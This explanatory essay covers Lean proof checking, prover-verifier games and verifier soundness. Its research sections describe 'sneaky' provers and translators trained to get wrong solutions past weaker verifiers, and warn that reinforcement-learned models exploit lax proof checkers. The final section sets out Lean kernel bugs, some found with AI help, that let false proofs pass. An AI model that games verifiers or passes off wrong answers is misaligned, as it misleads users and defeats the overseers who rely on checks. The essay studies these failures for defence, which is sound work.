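# Machine-Checkable Proofs and Verified Programs as the Limit of Legible AI Output

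## Formal proofs, proof checkers and legible answers

A machine-checkable proof is an argument written in a formal language, precise enough that a computer program can check every step against fixed rules. Some mathematicians have used such proofs for results that human referees could not confirm. AI researchers have adopted them because language models now give answers that users cannot verify unaided. Users can look over an answer for mistakes if they could have worked it out themselves, but if they turned to the model because the problem was too hard, they have little except the model's past record to judge the answer by.

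On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI's repository lists 300 of the remaining 719 main results, about 42 per cent, as formalised in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. For the others, someone has to read and judge the argument, which is slow even for experts and sometimes fails. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees of the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

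An answer is legible if a reader or checker weaker than its author can tell whether it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied legibility with a pair of language models. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, scored them from 0 to 1. The paper defines the ideal by two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness requires that the prover always gives a correct solution and that the verifier accepts it. Soundness requires that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model family could produce, including a prover that tries to fool it.

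No neural network or person fully meets these conditions. Kirchner and colleagues therefore work with relaxed versions, in which the prover is right most of the time and limited adversarial effort rarely gets a wrong solution past the verifier. Soft checkability is legibility to a fallible judge of this kind, such as a small model or a person short of time.

A proof checker replaces the judge with a fixed program and aims for full soundness. No invalid proof should pass, no matter who or what wrote it or how long the author searched for a weakness in the checker. The checker can't ensure completeness by itself, because it can accept a valid proof only after someone has found one.

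### A short proof in Lean

An ordinary proof is a text that persuades competent readers, and it leaves out whatever its author expects them to fill in. A formal proof justifies every inference and every step of a calculation by an earlier definition or theorem, and so on down to a small set of axioms and rules. According to Lean's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, logicians showed in the twentieth century that most if not all conventional methods of proof reduce to such a set. People rarely write proofs at this level of detail by hand. They use a proof assistant, software for writing statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them mechanically. Most AI work on formal proofs uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013.

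The sum of two even numbers is even. The ordinary proof takes one line: if a is twice s and b is twice t, then a + b is twice s + t. The Lean tutorial proves the same fact for the natural numbers, and an adaptation of its proof looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
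  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  refine ⟨s + t, ?_⟩
  rw [hs, ht, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there exists (`∃`) a number k with n = 2 * k. The word `Prop`, short for proposition, marks `IsEven n` as a statement that can be true or false.

The next two lines contain the theorem's name and statement. The theorem applies to any two natural numbers a and b, under the hypotheses that a is even (labelled `ha`) and b is even (labelled `hb`). The conclusion, `IsEven (a + b)`, follows the last single colon. An author who has not yet found a proof can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean then issues a warning that the theorem depends on a gap.

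The word `by` opens the proof. From here on, the author gives Lean instructions called tactics, and after each one the editor displays what remains to do. At the start it shows the hypotheses above and the goal below, behind the symbol `⊢`:

```
a b : Nat
ha : IsEven a
hb : IsEven b
⊢ IsEven (a + b)
```

The first `obtain` unpacks the hypothesis that a is even, which means that a is twice some number. It names that number s and records the equation a = 2 * s as `hs`. The second `obtain` does the same for b, with t and `ht`.

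To show that a + b is even, the author must supply a number whose double is a + b. The `refine` line supplies s + t and leaves a gap, `?_`, for the proof that this number works. The goal is now a + b = 2 * (s + t).

The last line proves the remaining equation by rewriting (`rw`). It replaces a with 2 * s and then b with 2 * t, and multiplies out the right-hand side with `Nat.mul_add`, the library's name for the distributive law. Both sides are now 2 * s + 2 * t, and `rw` automatically finishes a goal whose two sides are identical.

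The tactics are not themselves the proof. They are small programs, and what they build is a single expression, the proof term, which Lean will print on request. Lean's own printout is more cluttered, but a tidy term with the same content is:

```lean
fun a b ha hb =>
  Exists.elim ha (fun s (hs : a = 2 * s) =>
  Exists.elim hb (fun t (ht : b = 2 * t) =>
    Exists.intro (s + t)
      (hs ▸ ht ▸ (Nat.mul_add 2 s t).symm)))
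```

This is a function that takes two numbers and a proof that each is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. `Exists.elim` takes the number out of an existence claim, and `Exists.intro` packs a number together with the evidence for it. The triangle (`▸`) substitutes equals for equals, and `.symm` swaps the two sides of an equation. An author can also write the term directly instead of using tactics. In *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Freer and Subramanian (2026) prove one small theorem in three styles and get the same term each time.

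### Why a program can be a proof

A type classifies expressions. For example, `3` has the type `Nat`, and a function from numbers to numbers has the type `Nat → Nat`. Lean also treats a proposition as a type, the type of its own proofs. This works because the rules for building proofs match the rules for building programs, which logicians call the Curry–Howard correspondence. A proof of "if P then Q" is a method for turning any proof of P into a proof of Q, and a function from P to Q is such a method. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair with a proof of each. A proof that some number has a property is also a pair, made up of the number and a proof that it has the property, like s + t and its equation above. A false proposition is a type with no members. A computer can therefore decide whether the expression t proves P by going through t piece by piece to check whether it has type P. The Lean tutorial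 notes that one can take the correspondence as an account of what propositions really are or as a convenient coding trick, and that the checking is the same either way.

The kernel is the part of Lean that checks proofs. For the even-number theorem, it works out the type of each piece of the term. It checks that `Nat.mul_add 2 s t` proves 2 * (s + t) = 2 * s + 2 * t, that the substitutions turn this into the required equation, and that the whole function has the type the theorem states. The kernel accepts the proof if the types match and rejects it otherwise. In an example on a slide in de Moura's *Lean* (2026), someone tries to prove that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2 * k + 1 for some k, but gives 2 for k instead of 1, and Lean immediately rejects the proof.

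Lean's reference manual states that bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel checks every finished term. The same holds when a language model writes the tactics or the term. Even if the model produces a proof by guessing or by trying thousands of variants, the kernel applies the same standard. Freer and Subramanian compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, a short object that an untrusted party produces and a trusted verifier checks. They put Lean's main kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, which is small enough for other people to write their own. One independent checker, Nanoda, is written in Rust. The *Core language* chapter in the manual for Rocq Prover, another proof assistant, describes the same arrangement, in which tactics assemble a term and a kernel verifies its type.

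The proof above starts from almost nothing, but most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, the community library of definitions and proved theorems. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in it in March 2026, from 772 contributors. By July, it held about 283,000 theorems, according to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*. Even so, they report, projects at the research frontier routinely have to build missing background theory before they can state the theorem they want to prove.

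Mathlib has its own definition of evenness (n is even if n = r + r for some r), and it shortens the example. ZIB (2024), an introduction to Lean from a project that formalises well-known proofs, first proves the theorem for integers in six lines of tactics and then has Lean search the library for something quicker. The search returns a single line:

```lean
exact Int.even_add.mpr { mp := fun a ↦ hb, mpr := fun a ↦ ha }
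```

The one-line proof cites a library theorem that m + n is even exactly when m and n are both even or both odd. The kernel accepts both this proof and the longer one, but a newcomer will learn much less from the short proof about why the result holds.

Proof checkers can also be used on software. A specification formally states what a program must do, and someone can then prove that the program meets it. In an example from Freer and Subramanian, a function reads a list of access decisions, each "allow" or "deny", and the specification requires it to return "deny" if any decision in the list is "deny". The proof covers lists of every length, which testing cannot do, and the kernel checks it just as it checks the theorem about even numbers.

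### The claim and its five premises

This suggests that formal proof is the limit of legibility, the most that a weaker judge could ask for. A user who knows nothing about the subject could rely on an answer because a small, fixed program accepted it, and even a far more capable prover could not mislead that user. This claim rests on five premises.

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs. This is soundness, and it has to hold for more than the kernel. The axioms, the compiler and the hardware belong to the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be valid. The premise asserts that no flaw anywhere in that base, kernel bugs included, lets a false theorem through.

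2. The formal statement expresses what its author meant. Agreement of this kind is faithfulness. Lean's manual separates the question whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question what the theorem means, and the kernel settles only whether the proof is valid. For the even-number theorem the premise concerns the definition of `IsEven` and the statement below it. For a program it concerns the specification.

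3. Models can write such answers at a bearable cost. Part of the cost is the labour and computing time of finding a proof and spelling it out in full. Another part is what Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax, the capability lost when a model has to give checkable answers instead of merely correct ones. The premise asserts that the total is low enough for people to ask for formal answers where mistakes matter.

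4. The question has a formal statement at all. Theorems have one, and the Lean tutorial extends formal verification to claims that hardware, software, network protocols and some mechanical systems meet their specifications. The premise asserts that the questions on which people most need to check an AI system are of this kind, or that someone can bring them into it.

5. A checker's verdict is what people want from legibility. Kirchner and colleagues keep legibility apart from explainability, which gives an account of how the model reasoned, whether the reasoning was right or not. A legible answer only has to let its reader tell whether it is correct. De Moura recalls that the team of Johan Commelin verified a difficult theorem of the mathematician Peter Scholze in Lean without fully understanding the proof. On this premise the team lacked nothing that legibility was supposed to provide.

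The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the checker is unsound or the formal statement doesn't capture the intended question, an accepted answer can be wrong, and its user will trust it more than an answer without a proof. If proofs take too much effort to produce or questions are hard to state formally, accepted answers will be rarer but just as reliable. The premise about verdicts could fail even if every accepted answer were true and easy to obtain, because people might want reasons they can follow.

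## Answers that weaker models can check, and what the training costs

Researchers have measured the legibility tax for soft checkability. The training method behind the measurements began as a game between two neural networks.

### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, built the game around yes-or-no questions. A prover network sends a message about the question to a weaker verifier network, which then answers. Training rewards the verifier for the correct answer and the prover for a yes, whatever the truth. Let x be the question, y the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and z the message, and let p(y | x, z) be the probability that the verifier gives to answer y after reading the message. Training adjusts each network to make its own average loss as small as possible:

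```
verifier's loss = −log p(y | x, z)
prover's loss   = −log p(1 | x, z)
```

When the correct answer is yes, the prover and verifier have the same loss, and an informative message lowers it. When the correct answer is no, the prover can lower its loss only by misleading the verifier. The verifier can therefore rely on the prover's message only to the extent that it can check the message.

Whether the verifier learns to check depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in which network commits to its strategy first and in when the question becomes known. If the verifier knows the question before it commits, it can give a constant answer without using the message. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages. A pattern that differs between true and false cases would reveal the answer, so the prover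 does best by sending uninformative messages. If both commit at once, before the question is known, a working protocol is a stable outcome, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores every message.

The game works as intended when the verifier commits to a rule before the question is known and the prover then gives its best reply. Game theorists call a stable outcome of such a leader-follower game a Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols. A verifier with a weak rule could always do better by switching to a sound one, if one is available to it. A Lean kernel also commits first, since its rules are public and fixed before anyone submits a proof.

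One of their experiments used images that were 10 by 10 grids of red and blue squares, with one plus sign hidden in each image. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue, but it could see only part of the image, and the prover could tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

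The verifier's high accuracy during training could have depended on some telltale habit of the prover, so Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. They also used a numerical optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept. The verifier's precision, meaning the share of its yes answers that were right, was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A second verifier, trained only with a cooperative prover, had a precision of 0 in both tests. Its training had included no false claims, so it had learned to accept every message. Anil and colleagues caution that the first verifier may still accept some wrong proofs that their optimisers failed to find.

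### Checkability training with language models

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models solving grade-school word problems. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The team used problems from GSM, a public collection with known answers, and another 100,000 that they generated with ChatGPT. The prover trained on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. A program graded each solution only by its final answer.

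Training ran in rounds, and each round had two phases:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. It learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover, also reset to its original weights, solves problems under one of two instructions. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role it earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

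The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, then become part of the verifier's training data for the next round. A trick that worked in one round should fail in the next, so the prover has to find a new one.

The choice of reward affected how well training worked. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1 whether or not the solution fits. This puts convincing the verifier ahead of playing the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite priority, and training went worse. In that version, a solution that fit the role earned the verifier's score, and one that didn't got a flat penalty. Helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, which even a very small classifier could tell apart. The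 verifier could then score well by recognising the style without checking any mathematics.

With the better reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps each round to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. To check this result, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers only to fool the verifier. After the first round, none of them found an exploit within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three types of attack still worked against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round.

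The method also needs the right size gap between prover and verifier. Results were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive near-nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover stopped improving from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

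### The trial with people

Making answers legible to a small model is useful mainly if it also makes them legible to people. Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and never learned which of their judgements were right. The team collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

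The contractors read solutions from the starting model, from a prover trained only to get the right answer, and from the helpful prover after successive rounds. The correctness-only prover's solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answers. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round, and by the end they were as good at judging them as they were at judging the starting model's.

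The evidence on deliberate deception is weaker. Contractors spotted fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, which suggests that errors that fool a small verifier also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have distorted it.

### The measured tax

The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model, but its gain was half that of the prover trained only for correctness, according to OpenAI. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60 per cent with checkability training and 80 per cent without, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points. Together with OpenAI's figure, these accuracies imply that the starting model's accuracy was around 40 per cent.

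This result dates from 2024 and covers one family of models on one set of easy, fairly uniform problems. Kirchner and colleagues give a reason to think it overstates the accuracy lost by training for readability. Their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, so pressure to be readable also constrained the working. A model could instead solve the problem without that constraint and write the justification afterwards. The comparison also depends on when training stops. An earlier version of the correctness-only prover would have been less accurate and easier to read, but Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point.

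### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee put the separation into practice. They train a solver model only to get the right answer, then freeze its weights. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the solution in a form that is easy to check. The translator must keep the solver's final answer, a requirement Kim and Lee call faithfulness. This sense of the word is narrower than the one that means agreement between a formal statement and what its author meant.

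Kim and Lee also correct the definition of a checkable prover. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the prover to be right on every problem, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. A model can then fail on some problems and still be fully checkable, because the verifier will reject its wrong solutions.

The decoupled game has a faithful translator, a sneaky translator and a verifier. The sneaky translator sees the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator still has to argue for the wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects the argument.

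Kim and Lee started the solver and the translators from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. They trained the models on 16,000 grade-school problems over eight rounds and tested them on 1,024 others.

| System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
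| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The single prover lost much more accuracy here than in the OpenAI experiment, but this was not a strict replication. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training losses, gave the sneaky prover the true answer, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They add that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy. If so, letting it reason first might recover much of the loss without a separate translator.

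A translator that copies the answer will almost certainly preserve accuracy, so the experiment should be judged on whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee didn't test this with people, but they report that solutions became shorter and better structured. One of their example problems asks for the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The faithful translator's final version works out 42 and 126, then gives the total, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but gives 126 as the total. Both texts are equally tidy, and a reader has to notice what is missing from each. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to measure human judgement directly, as the OpenAI team did.

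### Completeness and soundness error

Both experiments measured how often particular attackers fooled the verifier, not how often a determined prover could. The theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful and untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier, has a stricter measure called soundness error. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the outputs of AI models. A verifier's soundness error s is a bound on its chance of accepting a wrong answer. The bound must hold for every question, wrong answer and prover, including a prover with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the verifier works. Completeness error is the chance that the verifier rejects a correct answer from a prover that does everything right. Amit and colleagues require it to be zero.

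These are properties of the verifier. Amit and colleagues define a separate quantity for the model, its verifiability β, which is the share of questions on which it gives an answer and convinces the verifier. A model with verifiability β must be correct on at least β − s of the questions, because the verifier wrongly accepts answers to at most s of them. They call a model with high verifiability a self-proving model. Because β is an average over questions, it affects only how often the user gets an accepted answer. The verifier's guarantee applies to each accepted answer, however unreliable the model is on other questions.

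The test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 252 and 105 it is 21. A model can prove this by giving the numbers −2 and 5, because −2 × 252 + 5 × 105 = 21. The verifier checks this sum and that 21 divides both 252 and 105. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can exceed 21. A false claim cannot pass, so the soundness error is exactly zero. For example, 42 fails because it doesn't divide 105, and 7 fails because any sum of multiples of 252 and 105 is a multiple of 21.

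Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. When trained to give only the answer, it was right 99.8 per cent of the time. They then trained it on answers with valid proofs attached, a method they call transcript learning, and it proved 60.3 per cent of its answers. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts, raised this to 78.3 per cent but took millions of steps. The best result came from training on proofs that also showed intermediate steps of the calculation, which produced a model that was correct on 98.6 per cent of the pairs and proved its answer on 96.0 per cent.

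The loss in this experiment is 1.2 percentage points if the user can still use unproved answers and 3.8 if the user discards them. Both figures are far below 20 points, but the task is also much simpler, and mathematicians already knew a short certificate for it.

Most of the human work goes into the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, whereas prover-verifier games use learned ones. Someone has to design a verifier for each function and prove it sound, and Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each function. They list models that write Lean proofs as a special case of self-proving models. In that case, the same kernel checks proofs of any statement that can be written in Lean.

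### When a person runs the checks

People who design verifiers by hand usually assume that every check runs correctly, which is reasonable when the verifier is a program but not when it is a person. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop that assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their verifier is a person with limited time who questions a language model about one fixed claim. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it at the first failed check or when time runs out.

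A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter what the model argues. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule with J requirements has no conflicts. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares it with the records, a schedule with a conflict has at least a 1/J chance of failing, however cleverly the model defends it. An explanation that only makes the schedule easier to understand adds no evidence, although it may help the organiser decide what to look at next.

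More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but raise the risk of rejecting a true one. If a false claim passes each check at most half the time, and a person carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, a false claim will pass ten checks at most about 0.1 per cent of the time. Even with perfect answers from the model, a true claim is guaranteed to pass all ten only about 82 per cent of the time, because any mistake by the person can lead to a rejection. Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks keep both risks below chosen limits. They also show that several small checks can meet limits that one large check can't, if the small ones are sufficiently easier to do.

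The theorems' conclusions are only as accurate as the error rates put into them, which Zhang and colleagues leave to be supplied for each application. Their simulations replaced the person with a second language model and used two sets of very hard questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For some pairs of models, but not others, answers that the verifying model accepted without asking for revision were more likely to be correct. In two stress tests, the prover was told to defend a wrong answer, and the verifying model rejected most of the defences.

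Studies with people have also had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which explanations from a language model made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In a study by Michael and colleagues (2023), a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An explanation helps readers judge an answer only if it gives them something they can check.

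### One scale for learned verifiers and kernels

Under the strict definition of soundness error, a verifier that always returns the same verdict on the same input has an error of either 0 or 1. If it accepts even one wrong answer, its error is 1, because the definition lets the prover find that answer and send it every time. Kirchner and colleagues' smallest verifiers would score 1, because attackers found wrong solutions that these verifiers rated as highly as right ones. A Lean kernel scores 1 if any flaw in it admits a false theorem, and 0 otherwise.

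Such a measure can't distinguish a verifier that fails after an hour of attack from one that has resisted for years. It is more informative to estimate how much searching it takes to find a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and to give the basis for that estimate.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Grounds for the estimate | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, after checkability training | Some, harder to find after each round | Attacks of limited length | Problems like those in its training data |
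| Person making local checks | At most a chosen share | A theorem, given the error rate of each check | Claims that split into such checks |
| Verifier for greatest common divisors | None | A short mathematical proof | One function |
| Lean kernel | None, if the trusted base is sound | Fixed logical rules and a small program that others can rewrite | Any statement written in Lean |

A learned verifier improves through exposure to attacks, but the evidence that it is reliable covers only attacks that someone has tried, and a stronger prover may find others. The guarantee for the greatest common divisor doesn't weaken as provers improve, and neither does the kernel's if its trusted base is correct.

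The checkers also differ in completeness. The verifier for greatest common divisors accepts a proof for every correct answer, and the Euclidean algorithm finds that proof quickly. A kernel accepts any valid proof that it has the time and memory to check, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in its logic. In practice, finding and writing the proofs that do exist is the greater obstacle. A small language model will accept a few readable lines, but it sometimes accepts wrong ones.

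### Where the scale misleads

A soundness error always refers to a particular question, and the judges in the table aren't all checking the same one. OpenAI prints two of the sneaky prover's solutions to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The right answer is 45. In the first round of training, the sneaky solution gives five times 9 as 36, a step Lean would reject. In the third round, the solution multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic is correct, so if someone wrote it in Lean as 5 × (3 × 5) = 75, the kernel would accept it. The mistake is in translating the words into the formula, and the kernel checks only the formula.

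The small verifier can catch these mistakes because it reads the problem as the user posed it and scores the whole solution, including the choice of what to multiply. For this kind of mistake, a verifier with a measurable error rate can be more useful than an error-free proof kernel. The same is true for many requests that nobody knows how to state formally, such as checking whether a summary leaves out something important or whether advice suits the person who asked for it.

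However, a learned verifier can be applied to far more kinds of questions than it has been tested on. Kirchner and colleagues needed a known correct answer to every training problem, and they tested on a single dataset. They hope that legibility learned on such problems will carry over to subjects without answer keys, but they did not test this. They also doubt that the method suits judgements that people make easily but can't put into words, such as recognising a face. A small model can still score an answer to a question with no answer key, but nobody can say how often that score is wrong.

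## How far the proof checker can be trusted

Lean's developers advertise a small proof-checking kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness". In July and August 2026, people working with language models found several ways to make that kernel accept a proof of `False`, a proposition that has no valid proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such proof is enough to make the kernel accept any statement. The developers fixed the bugs quickly, but the assumption that the kernel accepts only valid proofs now needs qualifying.

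### The de Bruijn criterion and the trusted base

A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if a separate program can check every proof it produces. That program must be short enough for a sceptic to read or rewrite from scratch.

In some systems, a theorem is a protected value inside the running program, and only a few trusted functions can create one. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) instead produce proof terms, which people can store and recheck with a different program. Peano Lab's university course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares the two designs and notes that neither is automatically sound.

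Carneiro (2024) explained in a forum discussion that Lean has two type checkers. One is part of the elaborator, the program that turns an author's text into terms. The other is the kernel, a much smaller program that serves as a backup in case the elaborator has a bug.

The trusted base of an accepted Lean proof includes:

- the logic, which consists of Lean's typing rules and three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when an author groups them into classes, and `Classical.choice` picks a member of any type that has one;
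- the kernel's code, which has to apply those rules without mistakes;
- the Lean runtime, which manages the kernel's memory, and GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers;
- the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, and the computer that runs it.

Readers also rely on the software that passes a theorem from the author's file to the kernel and then displays it on the screen, and this software is the easiest part to fool.

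### How a file can compile without proving its theorem

Lean authors can write their own notation, tactics and metaprograms (programs that run while Lean processes a file), so a file can compile without proving the theorem it displays. The simplest way is to leave a gap with `sorry`, which triggers only a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which may be false or may be the theorem itself. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` uses.

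Proofs that consist largely of computation may require trust in more than the kernel. The kernel can do the computation itself, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead runs it as compiled code and records the result as a new axiom, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. *The Rank of 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F₂ Is 23* (Tomar, 2026) gives a proof of each kind that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 takes at least 23 multiplications. One version runs the largest checks through `native_decide`, which adds an axiom for each evaluation. In the other, the kernel evaluates every check, and the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

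Compiled code is a risk because it can behave differently from the definition it is supposed to implement. While experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, the security firm Trail of Bits found such a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts parts of strings. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents the result, a very short "proof" of the theorem that Lean marked as checked. The flaw was not in the kernel, but it was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

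A metaprogram can also add a declaration to Lean's store of accepted theorems without sending it to the kernel. Later proofs can cite it like any other theorem.

lean4checker, one of several tools that look for these problems, passes every declaration in a compiled file through the kernel again, which exposes invalid ones that a metaprogram added without a kernel check. It doesn't restrict the axioms or compare the theorem with a separate copy of the intended one. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines addition as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The file passes lean4checker and the axiom listing, and Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

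SafeVerify, Comparator and AXLE compare the submission with a second file that contains the statement to prove. A redefined plus sign should then show up as a mismatch, although none of these tools can check whether the second file expresses what its author meant. AXLE, a cloud service from the company Axiom Math (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), rejects a submission that contains `sorry`, uses an axiom beyond the standard three, changes the statement or marks its declarations as unsafe. It doesn't pass the declarations through the kernel again, so it can miss one that the kernel never checked. SafeVerify and Comparator do pass them through the kernel again, and they add further safeguards such as sandboxing.

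| Tool | Catches `sorry`, added axioms and `native_decide` | Catches a changed statement | Catches declarations the kernel never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | No | No | Yes |
| AXLE | Yes | Yes | No |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AXLE's designers accepted the gap for the sake of speed. On 1,000 requests from real use, its median time was under a second, about 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than Comparator. Xin and colleagues consider unchecked declarations rare in AI-generated proofs. They also warn that a model trained with reinforcement learning will learn to exploit a verifier that accepts `sorry` or unsound axioms. Training would also reward an unchecked declaration if a model happened to produce one that passed, so the gap may cause harm in training even if it is harmless for occasional users.

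### The Collatz "disproof" of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of Nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it.

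Leonardo de Moura later explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian excerpted on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug concerned inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might be a label together with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the type of trees appears inside another type, the type of lists. To check it, the kernel first replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates.

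Some types take parameters. A list type, for example, takes the type of its entries. A parameter is a phantom if nothing stored in the type mentions it. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters and the expressions the author had supplied for them. It did not type-check those expressions, so an author could supply an ill-typed one and use it to prove `False`.

Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks these expressions before the definition reaches the kernel. An attacker needed a metaprogram that passed the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura classifies the bug as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory.

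Nanoda checked the expressions that the official kernel skipped, but older versions had an unrelated bug in how they checked projections. A projection takes one component out of a structure, such as the first number of a pair, and includes the name of the structure's type. The older versions did not verify that name. Kumar's proof contained an expression that the official kernel skipped and the old Nanoda wrongly accepted.

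On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix one hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. Jeremy Chen had separately reported the Nanoda bug, which Nanoda's developers fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

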